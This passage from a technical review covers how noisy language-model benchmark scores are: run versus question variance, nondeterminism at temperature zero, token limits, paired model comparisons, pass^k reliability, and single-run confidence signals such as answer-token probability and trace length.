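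For a fixed number of answers, adding questions therefore reduces the error more than adding runs. Sixteen runs on each of the 30 questions in the first row give 480 answers and an error of 6.2 points. One run on each of 480 similar questions would give an error of 2.3 points. But suitable questions are often scarce, and AIME provides only 30 a year.

Question noise matters when estimating how well a model does at mathematics in general. Someone who only wants to know how the model does on these 30 problems, for instance to check a published score, can ignore question noise and make the error as small as they like with enough runs.

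A common mistake is to treat every answer as independent when each question is run several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error of the average was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 answers as independent gave 2.5. That figure keeps shrinking as runs are added, even though there are still only 20 tasks. Related questions cause a similar problem. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

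### How much scores vary in practice

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each on three mathematics tests (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, April 2025). They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs.

The upper end of that range, 15 points, is too high for sampling noise. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the standard deviation across independent runs can be at most 9.1 points, which happens when every p_q is 0.5. The 15 points may instead be the gap between the best and worst runs. The paper's main results are more plausible. On AIME 2024, with ten runs per model, the standard deviations are 3.3 to 7.7 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the models that other groups trained from it. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, with three runs per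 model, they are 0.1 to 1.9 points.

The original distilled model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. At that average, the total standard error of a single run is √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points. Roughly a third of the variance therefore came from differences between runs and two thirds from the questions.

Noise of this size can hide a real improvement or make one appear where there is none. Gains of 10 to 15 points had been reported for OpenRS, three models made by training the distilled model further with reinforcement learning. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the three under uniform conditions, they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the original. Of the tested models trained this way, only DeepScaleR kept a clear lead across the tests, with 37.0% on AIME 2024.

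The paper illustrates this by showing that the improvements of recent methods all fall within the spread of the original model's runs. That spread is a fair standard for judging a single run but too strict for an average of ten. FastCuRL averaged 36.3%, which is 7.6 points above the original model. Run-to-run variation gives that gap a standard error of only about 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the runs. FastCuRL's lead was smaller on AIME 2025, at 4.7 points, and the researchers suspect overfitting to the older problems.

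Several studies from 2026 report much smaller spreads. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on the same AIME problems. Three evaluations with different random seeds gave 32.5%, 33.5% and 34.0%, a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Each score was an average of 32 runs, which reduces run-to-run noise by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. A single run would therefore have had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, similar to that of the small reasoning models of 2025.

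Scores also vary less from run to run on larger tests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The models worked as agents, issuing commands and reading the results, in two software frameworks and at two temperatures. Each of the twelve combinations was run ten times, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, found that almost 90% of results varied by less than 1 point over three runs. The largest standard deviation, 4.2 points, was on a test of 100 questions.

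| Study | Questions | Runs behind each score | Standard deviation between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, distilled 1.5B model | 30 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues, 4B instruction-tuned model | 30 | 32 | 0.8 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, three coding models | 500 | 1 | 0.7–1.8 |
| *Jais 3*, most variable test | 100 | 1 | up to 4.2 |

These small spreads are not error bars for a model's general ability. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) repeated a vision model's tests with three seeds at temperature 0 and found standard deviations below 0.5 points. It warned against using them to judge whether two models differ, because they leave out the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

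Some strong models seem to have a probability of success near 0 or 1 on most tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times at low reasoning effort on 50 computer-use tasks. The model fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. These counts imply run noise of about 1.3 points and a total single-run error of about 4.7 points. By contrast, *AgentLens* (2026) chose a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, because it was likely to be unstable. In five runs on 32 coding scenarios, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

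A model can be this consistent because its training narrowed its answers or because most of the tasks are easy for it, and the counts do not distinguish between these causes. They suggest, however, that noise estimates from one model will not apply to another. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting in images, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3. Estimates from three runs are rough, but that alone is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference.

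### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

Because computers round numbers, the same prompt often produces different text from run to run, even at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), where the sampler makes no random choices.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds along the way. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 again gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, and the order in which it combines them can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. On a shared server, the batch size depends on other users' requests.

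These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (originally titled *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). One run assigned a probability of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have", while another assigned 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have", so greedy decoding chose different words. Because every later token depends on the text before it, the two traces can then diverge and may reach different answers.

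Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups. Each set-up used one of two GPU types, either two or four GPUs, and one of three batch sizes. They compared BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, with FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in points.

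| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

With greedy decoding on varied hardware, the first model's standard deviation of 9.15 points is about as large as independent variation on 30 questions can produce. Greedy decoding was therefore no more stable than ordinary random sampling, which gave the same model a standard deviation of 6.3 points in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The length of its traces also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per AIME problem. On MATH-500, over 90% of its outputs diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

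The two reasoning models varied more than the two instruction-tuned ones. Their longer traces are a likely reason, since longer traces contain more near-ties. But the gap on AIME probably overstates the effect, because instruction-tuned models of this size solve few AIME problems, so their scores have less room to vary. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500.

Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also adds variance when the model samples at random, but their evidence for this is weaker. They averaged 64 runs per AIME problem at a temperature of 0.7 and compared six set-ups. For the Qwen-based reasoning model, the standard deviation between set-ups was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. Sampling noise alone would give about 0.8 (6.3 divided by √64). Rounding therefore seems to add little variance when researchers average many randomly sampled runs.

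A small difference between runs can change whether an agent solves a problem. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-32B twice at temperature 0 on a problem from the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one trace continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. In the first run, the model searched one file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the problem. In general, temperature 0 only delayed the point at which runs diverged. For one model, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56. The standard deviation of the scores did not fall, and for some models it rose.

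Engineers can remove the rounding differences, but doing so takes more memory or computing time. Computing everything in FP32 doubles both compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverge. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes an approach from He and Thinking Machines Lab that makes the order of addition independent of the batch size. This approach slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and gives repeatable results only on one type of GPU. The paper's own method, ReproFuse, produces identical output on different types of GPU.

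Identical output makes an experiment repeatable but doesn't improve the score as an estimate, because the model repeats the same lucky or unlucky answer every time. In the formula, every p_q becomes 0 or 1, so all the variance is in the question term, which extra runs cannot reduce.

### Temperature and token limits change the score itself

Miller advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can increase the variance between questions. For example, if a model's chance p_q of answering a true-or-false question q correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark, the variance of p_q is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so p_q becomes 0 or 1 and its variance rises to 1/4. This is three times the minimum variance that averaging repeated runs could have reached at the original temperature.

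Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In Miller's second example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and the expected score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature 0. With long traces, the average can fall instead, because picking the most likely token at each step may not lead to the model's most common answer. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a reasoning model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another coding model, Devstral 2, scored nearly the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0 (63.5% and 63.8%).

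Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found that accuracy changed by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures generally gave better peak accuracy but more variation between runs. Changing top-p moved accuracy by up to 8 points. They recommend choosing the best settings for each model and keeping them fixed across tests. Before their study, developers had reported AIME scores for similar models at temperatures from 0 to 0.7, using 1 to 64 runs.

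Their comparison of hardware needs more caution. Average AIME scores over several runs differed across five computing clusters by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 6 for a 7-billion-parameter model. If each score was an average of ten runs and a single run has a standard deviation of 6 points, five such averages would typically span about 4 points by chance. Hardware probably explains only part of the difference.

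A token limit affects scores more predictably, because a run is scored as wrong if its trace reaches the limit before the model has written its answer. Suppose a model would be right in 80% of runs without a limit, but a quarter of those correct traces are longer than the limit. Its measured accuracy is then 60%, and more runs will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 80%. The loss is greatest on hard problems, which tend to need the longest traces.

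Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, tested the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with a limit of 8,192 tokens and got 17.5% on AIME 2024 and 76.2% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and got 28.7% and 84.9%. The two studies also differed in other settings, so the limit may not account for the whole gap. When Gkountouras and colleagues cut the limit for the same model from 4,608 to 3,072 tokens, its score on a set of 83 competition problems fell from 66.0% to 57.3%. The ranking of the training methods they compared stayed the same, but methods that lengthen or shorten traces could easily change rank under a tighter limit.

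### Comparing two models

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. If both answered the same questions, the comparison can be much more precise than either score. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. For models A and B with K runs each, the variance of the gap is

Var(gap) = [Var(p_A − p_B) + (E(p_A(1 − p_A)) + E(p_B(1 − p_B))) / K] / n

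where p_A and p_B are the two models' chances on the same question. Question noise now depends only on how much the models' advantage varies from question to question. To estimate the error, one subtracts the two average scores on each question and computes the standard error of those differences.

On the 30 questions from the first example, model A has probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If model B has probabilities of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.15, its expected lead is 8.3 points.

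| Runs per question | Standard error, scores treated separately | Standard error, paired by question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 9.7 |
| 16 | 8.8 | 2.6 |

With one run, neither method can detect B's lead. With sixteen runs, the paired error is less than a third of the lead, but comparing the separate scores still doesn't detect it. Pairing removes most of the question noise and repetition removes most of the run noise, so each is of limited use without the other. Repeated runs can therefore be worthwhile in a comparison even when they barely improve the estimate of either model's ability.

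Milletarì and Kundu found a similar gain in precision with real data. They tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 104 booking tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. The standard error of the 9.3-point difference is 4.8 points if the two scores are treated as independent, but 1.1 points if they are paired by task.

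Paired comparisons can still be inconclusive when a test is small. Gkountouras and colleagues estimated paired errors by repeatedly resampling the questions. Their method, trained on the AIME 2024 problems without the answers, improved the score on those problems by 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 19.8. When they trained on other problems and tested on AIME 2025, the gain was 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 6.8, which includes zero. Both comparisons used 32 runs per question, so most of the remaining uncertainty came from having only 30 questions.

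For a fixed set of questions, a standard formula gives the number of complete runs each model needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, the number is about

runs per model ≈ 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. With the median σ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a gap of 2 points needs nine runs per model and a gap of 1 point needs 36. Their calculation covers run noise only, so it can establish which model is better on these 500 problems but not on software problems in general.

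Training the same model again with a different random seed produces a slightly different model, which adds further noise to comparisons between training methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that retraining moved scores about twice as much as the sampling error from choosing 1,000 questions. But in three training runs by Gkountouras and colleagues, scores on the 83 competition problems had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. When a model grades the answers, its errors and inconsistencies add more noise.

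### The chance of being right every time

An average score hides whether a model is reliable on some questions or erratic on all of them. Pass^k measures this. It is the probability that all k runs on a question are right, whereas pass@k requires only one right run. For a single question, pass^k is p_q to the power of k. If c out of K runs are right, the unbiased estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(K, k)

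which is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only right answers. The score for a test is the average over its questions. Raising the observed success rate to the power of k gives estimates that are too high on average. If four out of five runs are right, for example, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is 0, while 0.8 to the power of 5 is 0.33.

The two models in the first table both average 50%, but their pass^4 scores differ. The model with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 24%, while the one with 0.98 and 0.02 scores 46%. Raising the overall average to the fourth power would wrongly give 6% for both, because that calculation assumes every question is equally hard. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when success probabilities vary between questions, the true pass^k is at least as high as the result of this calculation.

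Agents are often much less reliable than their average scores imply. In one of the two frameworks that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of problems per run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five runs, but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). In the other framework, Devstral 2 averaged 63.5%, with a pass^5 of 49.1%. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, scores were two to three times as high when agents had to solve a task at least once in three runs as when they had to solve it in all three. GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent on the 50 computer tasks in *cua-speedrun*, with an average of 87.2% and a pass^5 of 84%.

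Reliability in this sense differs from consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent repeatedly succeeds or repeatedly fails at the same task, so an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that review patient records and return one of four conclusions. It measures consistency separately from reliability, as the share of cases on which every run returns the same conclusion. This share equals pass^k plus the share of cases on which every run makes the same mistake. If all runs agree on 75% of cases and pass^k is 60%, the agent repeats the same error on the other 15%, and more runs would probably not reveal it to a user who does not know the right answer.

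## Estimating confidence from a single run

Repeated runs take a lot of compute, so users often have to judge an answer from a single run. If a model answers directly, the probability of its answer tokens is a natural measure of confidence. After a reasoning trace, that probability mainly measures how well the answer fits the trace, and a wrong answer can fit a wrong trace perfectly. Researchers have therefore looked for better signals in the trace and in the model's internal states.

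### What the answer-token probability measures after a trace

A reasoning model samples a trace r and then an answer a, but the answer-token probability, P(a | x, r), leaves out the uncertainty from sampling the trace. Suppose that 60% of a model's traces conclude A and 40% conclude B, and that the model then gives the matching answer with probability 0.99. Nearly every run will return an answer with a token probability of 0.99, although the overall probability of A is only about 0.60. Users who receive A and users who receive B see the same number, so it can't help them decide whether to trust the answer. If the model had answered directly with the same overall preferences, the token probability of A would have been about 0.60, a useful warning that the answer was uncertain.

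A single run cannot show the overall probability P(a | x), which is not quite what the user wants anyway. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty about a question, U(x), from uncertainty about one reasoning path, U(x, r). The second concerns the probability that the answer is correct, given the question and this particular trace. Single-run methods are meant to estimate that probability, and the answer-token probability is the candidate estimate that takes the least compute.

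### Tests on vision-language models

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured how much less useful the answer-token probability is as a confidence estimate when a model reasons first. They tested four vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question directly, and again after a prompt to reason step by step. They also compared Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, answering directly, with Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, the version trained to reason.

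The four tests were OK-VQA (questions about photographs that need outside knowledge), MathVista (mathematics with figures), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions shown as images) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming the breed of a cat or dog). Reasoning should help little in naming breeds, so the pet test served as a control.

Welch and colleagues computed three main measures from the L tokens of the final answer:

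sequence probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · Σₗ log pₗ)

mean token entropy = (1/L) · Σₗ Hₗ

Here pₗ is the probability of token l given everything before it, including any trace, and Hₗ is the entropy of the model's distribution at that position. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a sequence probability of 0.72 and a perplexity of 1.18. Sequence probability shrinks as answers get longer. Perplexity corrects for this, though it matters little here because answers averaged between one and four tokens.

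The main yardstick was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Imagine that a user discards answers one at a time, least confident first, and tracks the error rate among those that remain. If the order is random, the error rate stays flat on average. If the order is perfect, all the wrong answers go first. The ratio is

PRR = (area between the random curve and the measure's curve) / (area between the random curve and the perfect curve)

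A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, a random one 0, and one that tends to put wrong answers on top scores below 0. With four answers, one of them wrong, the random error rate is 25%. A perfect ranking discards the wrong answer first, so the error rate drops to 0 and stays there. That is 25 points below random at each of three steps, or 75 in total. If the wrong answer has the second-lowest confidence, the error rate rises to 33% after the first discard and then falls to 0 for the last two steps. The total is then −8 + 25 + 25, or about 42, and the PRR is 42/75, or 0.56. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the ranking, so it is largely independent of accuracy.

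The table gives the PRR of sequence probability for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Test | Instruct, direct answer | Instruct, prompted to reason | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 (79.3%) | 0.231 (76.2%) | 0.120 (77.2%) |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 (55.9%) | 0.241 (52.1%) | 0.110 (56.0%) |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 (38.1%) | 0.123 (46.0%) | 0.357 (56.6%) |
| MathVista | 0.432 (63.6%) | 0.219 (70.4%) | 0.011 (80.3%) |

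On MathVista, the Thinking model was right far more often than the Instruct model, but its answer-token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. Perplexity and entropy behaved similarly, with the PRR of mean token entropy falling from 0.413 for Instruct to −0.056 for Thinking. Ranking also worsened on the pet images, without any gain in accuracy.

Prompting the other three models to reason had the same effect. The PRR of sequence probability fell for all four models on all four tests, by 0.08 to 0.64. Agreement across ten runs held up much better, with a PRR of 0.767 for the Thinking model on MathVista.

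Welch and colleagues describe the loss as greater for the trained reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, than for the prompted Instruct version. That holds on three tests, but on MMMU-Pro-Vision the Thinking model lost much less. The two models also differ in weights and sampling settings, and on MathVista the Thinking model wrote about 1,370 tokens of reasoning on average, compared with 170 for the Instruct model. The comparison between direct and prompted answers has fewer confounding differences, because the weights stay the same.

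If a model assigned a probability of 100% to every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) would equal its error rate. The Thinking model's ECE was 0.228 on the pet images (error rate 22.8%), 0.433 on MMMU-Pro-Vision (43.4%) and 0.189 on MathVista (19.7%). Its answer-token probabilities on these tests were therefore about as informative as a constant 100%, much like the 0.99 in the example with answers A and B.

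### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues call the mechanism implicit answer conditioning. As a reasoning trace converges on a conclusion, it makes that conclusion the predictable continuation, whether or not it is correct. In one of their examples, the model answers "3 inches" both with and without reasoning, although the correct answer is 2. The probability of its answer rises sharply as the trace settles on 3, and ends higher than it was without reasoning.

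Let s(a | x) be the confidence in answer a to question x without the trace r, and s(a | x, r) the confidence with it. Implicit answer conditioning predicts that the difference s(a | x, r) − s(a | x) is positive on average and about equally large for right and wrong answers. An increase that is the same for both does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Welch and colleagues cut reasoning traces on MathVista at successive points and recorded the probability of the final answer at each point. The probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the trace ended in a right or wrong answer. Answer-token probabilities were also higher when the trace mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers alone. Length does not explain the rise, since longer traces tended to have lower confidence.

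The most direct test masked every exact mention of the final answer in the trace, kept the answer itself fixed, and recomputed its probability. The control masked the same number of random tokens. The table shows the PRR of sequence probability for Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct on questions where the trace contained the answer (3,900 for OK-VQA).

| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no trace | 0.498 | 0.522 |
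| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer masked in the trace | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

Masking the answer recovered about 94% of the loss on OK-VQA, which is strong evidence for the mechanism, but only about 21% on MathVista. The steps of a calculation can determine its result without stating it, so removing the stated answer may leave most of the conditioning in place. The result for random tokens shows that masking also damages mathematical reasoning, which may hide part of the benefit.

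Welch and colleagues found an extreme version of the effect when they asked the model to reason and answer several more times with its earlier traces and answers still in context. On 200 MathVista questions, the probability of the answer rose to nearly 1 after a single repetition. Asking a model to reason again in the same conversation is therefore a poor way to measure its original confidence.

### How far this carries to text-only models

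The problem may be worse for images than for text. An image can be hard to read, and once a trace has settled on one reading, the answer tokens no longer reflect the doubt. The two-draw formula applies equally to text, but there is less evidence on the size of the effect for text.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 weights, which rules out training as the cause of any difference. He then fitted a linear score that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the log-probability of the answer tokens had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so a higher probability lowered the score when reasoning was on.

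This reversal did not appear in the 32-billion-parameter model, where the weight was negative both without reasoning (−0.080) and with it (−0.379). The weight also depends on the other five signals in the combined score, so it does not show how well the answer-token probability ranks answers on its own. The AUROC of a related measure, the entropy of the answer tokens, ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks within a single model. There is good reason to distrust the answer-token probability in text-only reasoning models until someone has tested it on the task in question, but the evidence does not yet support expecting losses as large as those on images.

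### Trace length

The simplest sign of confidence in a trace is its length. Reasoning models tend to write more when they answer incorrectly, so a shorter trace is more likely to be right. Counting tokens requires neither token probabilities nor the text of the trace, so it works even with OpenAI's models, for which users see only the number of reasoning tokens.

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested six reasoning models with 7 or 32 billion parameters on ten sets of questions, mostly about knowledge. Averaged over the question sets, the AUROC of trace length was within 2 or 3 points of that of stated confidence, on a scale where guessing scores 50. For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, trace length averaged 72.8 and ranged from 61.6 to 81.0. When the researchers put both signals on a common scale and added them, the sum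 beat either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons on the 32-billion-parameter models.

Devic and colleagues tested whether trace length predicts correctness only because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. They sorted 10,000 mathematics questions by difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o, and found that length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level.

*ShorterBetter* (2025) provides stronger evidence because it compares runs on the same problem. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 each answered 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems that a model got right in some runs and wrong in others, the wrong responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7-billion-parameter one. Some of this gap may come from runs that hit a token limit before finishing, which are necessarily both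 long and wrong.

Training might also create the link artificially. The original form of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so longer wrong responses incur a smaller penalty per token. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 55.8 before training to 58.5 with GRPO and 59.1 with Dr. GRPO. The effect was small in this experiment, but it evidently does not require the division.

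The researchers favor an explanation based on forking tokens, such as "maybe", "wait" and "alternatively", where the model's next-token distribution tends to have high entropy. A trace with many forks is usually long, and counting occurrences of the 50 highest-entropy tokens gave OpenThinker2-32B an AUROC of 0.738, about the same as length. Counting only the best single token gave 0.724, but the researchers chose that token for each test after seeing which worked best. Althoubi found that such counts may add little information beyond length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after he removed the part that length predicts.

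Althoubi also disputes the claim that length becomes informative only through reasoning training. On MATH-500, the AUROC of length averaged 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four models that answered without trained reasoning. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest value. He attributes the disagreement to the type of question. Responses to open mathematics problems vary widely in length with or without reasoning training, while direct answers to multiple-choice questions are all short. On multiple-choice tests, his AUROCs for length ranged from 0.521 to 0.798, which covers the range Devic and colleagues reported.

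The length of a reasoning trace is a weak guide to whether an individual answer is right. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one on each of four benchmarks, but the two distributions overlapped too much for length alone to show whether a given answer was right. Devic and colleagues, who tested only Qwen models, found that length worked less well where accuracy was low. *SELFDOUBT* reports that length is inconsistent across models and proposes instead to measure whether self-checking in the trace offsets the expressions of doubt.

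A token count also can't be converted directly into a probability. A user needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong to learn that, say, traces above 8,000 tokens are right half the time. Developers now influence length directly, through effort settings and length penalties during training, so a threshold found at one setting will probably not hold at another.

### Token probabilities along the trace

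Token probabilities within the trace can show where the model was uncertain before it answered. The simplest way to use them is to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the output, which gives the sequence probability. Unlike the answer-token probability, this product includes the probability of the sampled trace, so every uncertain step lowers it. For OpenThinker2-32B, Devic and colleagues found that sequence probability had an average AUROC of 74.4, slightly better than length. The two signals overlap because every extra token also lowers the product.

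Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a different formula. At each position i they take the k most likely tokens and compute

Cᵢ = −(1/k) · Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

where Pᵢ(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely token. Despite the minus sign, a higher value means more confidence, because when one token dominates, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.34.

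The average of Cᵢ over a whole trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. Fu and colleagues instead average it within a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, and score the trace by the lowest window average or by the mean of the lowest 10%. Tail confidence uses only the last 2,048 tokens. All these scores require the top k probabilities at every position. Users can record these from open models, but not from the closed models of late 2026 during reasoning.

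Fu and colleagues mainly tested the scores as a way to filter many runs. They drew 512 runs per problem and chose the answer either by a majority vote among all the runs or by a confidence-weighted vote among the 10% with the highest tail confidence. The accuracies below are percentages. HMMT is a mathematics competition for school students.

| Model and test | Single run | Majority of 512 | Most confident 10% |
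|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The filter compares runs on the same question, so a gain means that the score distinguishes good runs from bad ones. On HMMT, the filter gained about four problems out of 30 for DeepSeek-R1-8B but lost about one for gpt-oss-120b. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to traces that are wrong but confident. Weighting all 512 votes by average confidence, without filtering, changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in any of their tests. A score that helps choose among runs, as in these tests, may still give a poor estimate of the probability that a single run is correct.

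*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tests single traces more directly. It records uncertainty at each point of a trace and describes the resulting curve by a few features, such as its slope and how close it is to a straight line. Entropy fell during both correct and incorrect traces, but their averages differed in some sections. Across five models, the features predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.807. The test problems were school-level arithmetic and artificial logic puzzles, which are much easier than the problems people now use reasoning models for.

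### Counting the tokens where two models disagree

An earlier method estimates confidence by selecting the trace tokens most relevant to the answer and multiplying their probabilities. Li, Liu and colleagues found that replacing all these probabilities with a single constant generally improved calibration. The number of selected tokens seemed to matter more than their probabilities, so the researchers looked for a better kind of token to count.

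Their method, Divergent Token Confidence, feeds a finished trace to a second model and compares the two models' next-token distributions at every position. If these distributions are P and Q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

where H is entropy. It is 0 when the models agree completely and at most 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.37. A token counts as divergent if this value exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set for each model family on a small validation set. Confidence starts at 95% for a trace with no divergent tokens, drops by 9 points for each one, and stays at 5% from the tenth onwards. A trace with three has a confidence of 68%.

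The standard version needs the token probabilities of the model that wrote the trace. Another version compares two outside models and needs only the trace's text. Neither can be used on the leading closed models, because their developers hide the trace.

Across eight models and four sets of mathematics problems, the method had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 13.0%, compared with 35.0% for stated confidence and 32.7% to 42.4% for scores based on the probabilities or entropies of all the tokens. When two outside models judged traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, ECE was 13.7% to 16.3%, compared with 32.1% to 40.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence.

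The averages include some weak results. Qwen2.5-32B solved only 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems, and the method's ECE there was 28.3%, far worse than its 6.6% on MATH-500. Even a well-calibrated score may not distinguish correct from incorrect answers within a test.

A more serious doubt is whether the method works on long traces. Qwen3-32B scored 28.3% on AIME 2024 in these tests, compared with 80.6% for a single run in Fu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that its full reasoning mode was off or that a limit cut it short. Two models have many more places to disagree in a trace of 10,000 tokens, and a scale that reaches its minimum at ten disagreements might give most such traces the lowest confidence. Showing that the count adds information beyond trace length would require comparing the two on models that reason at full length.

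### Probes on internal states

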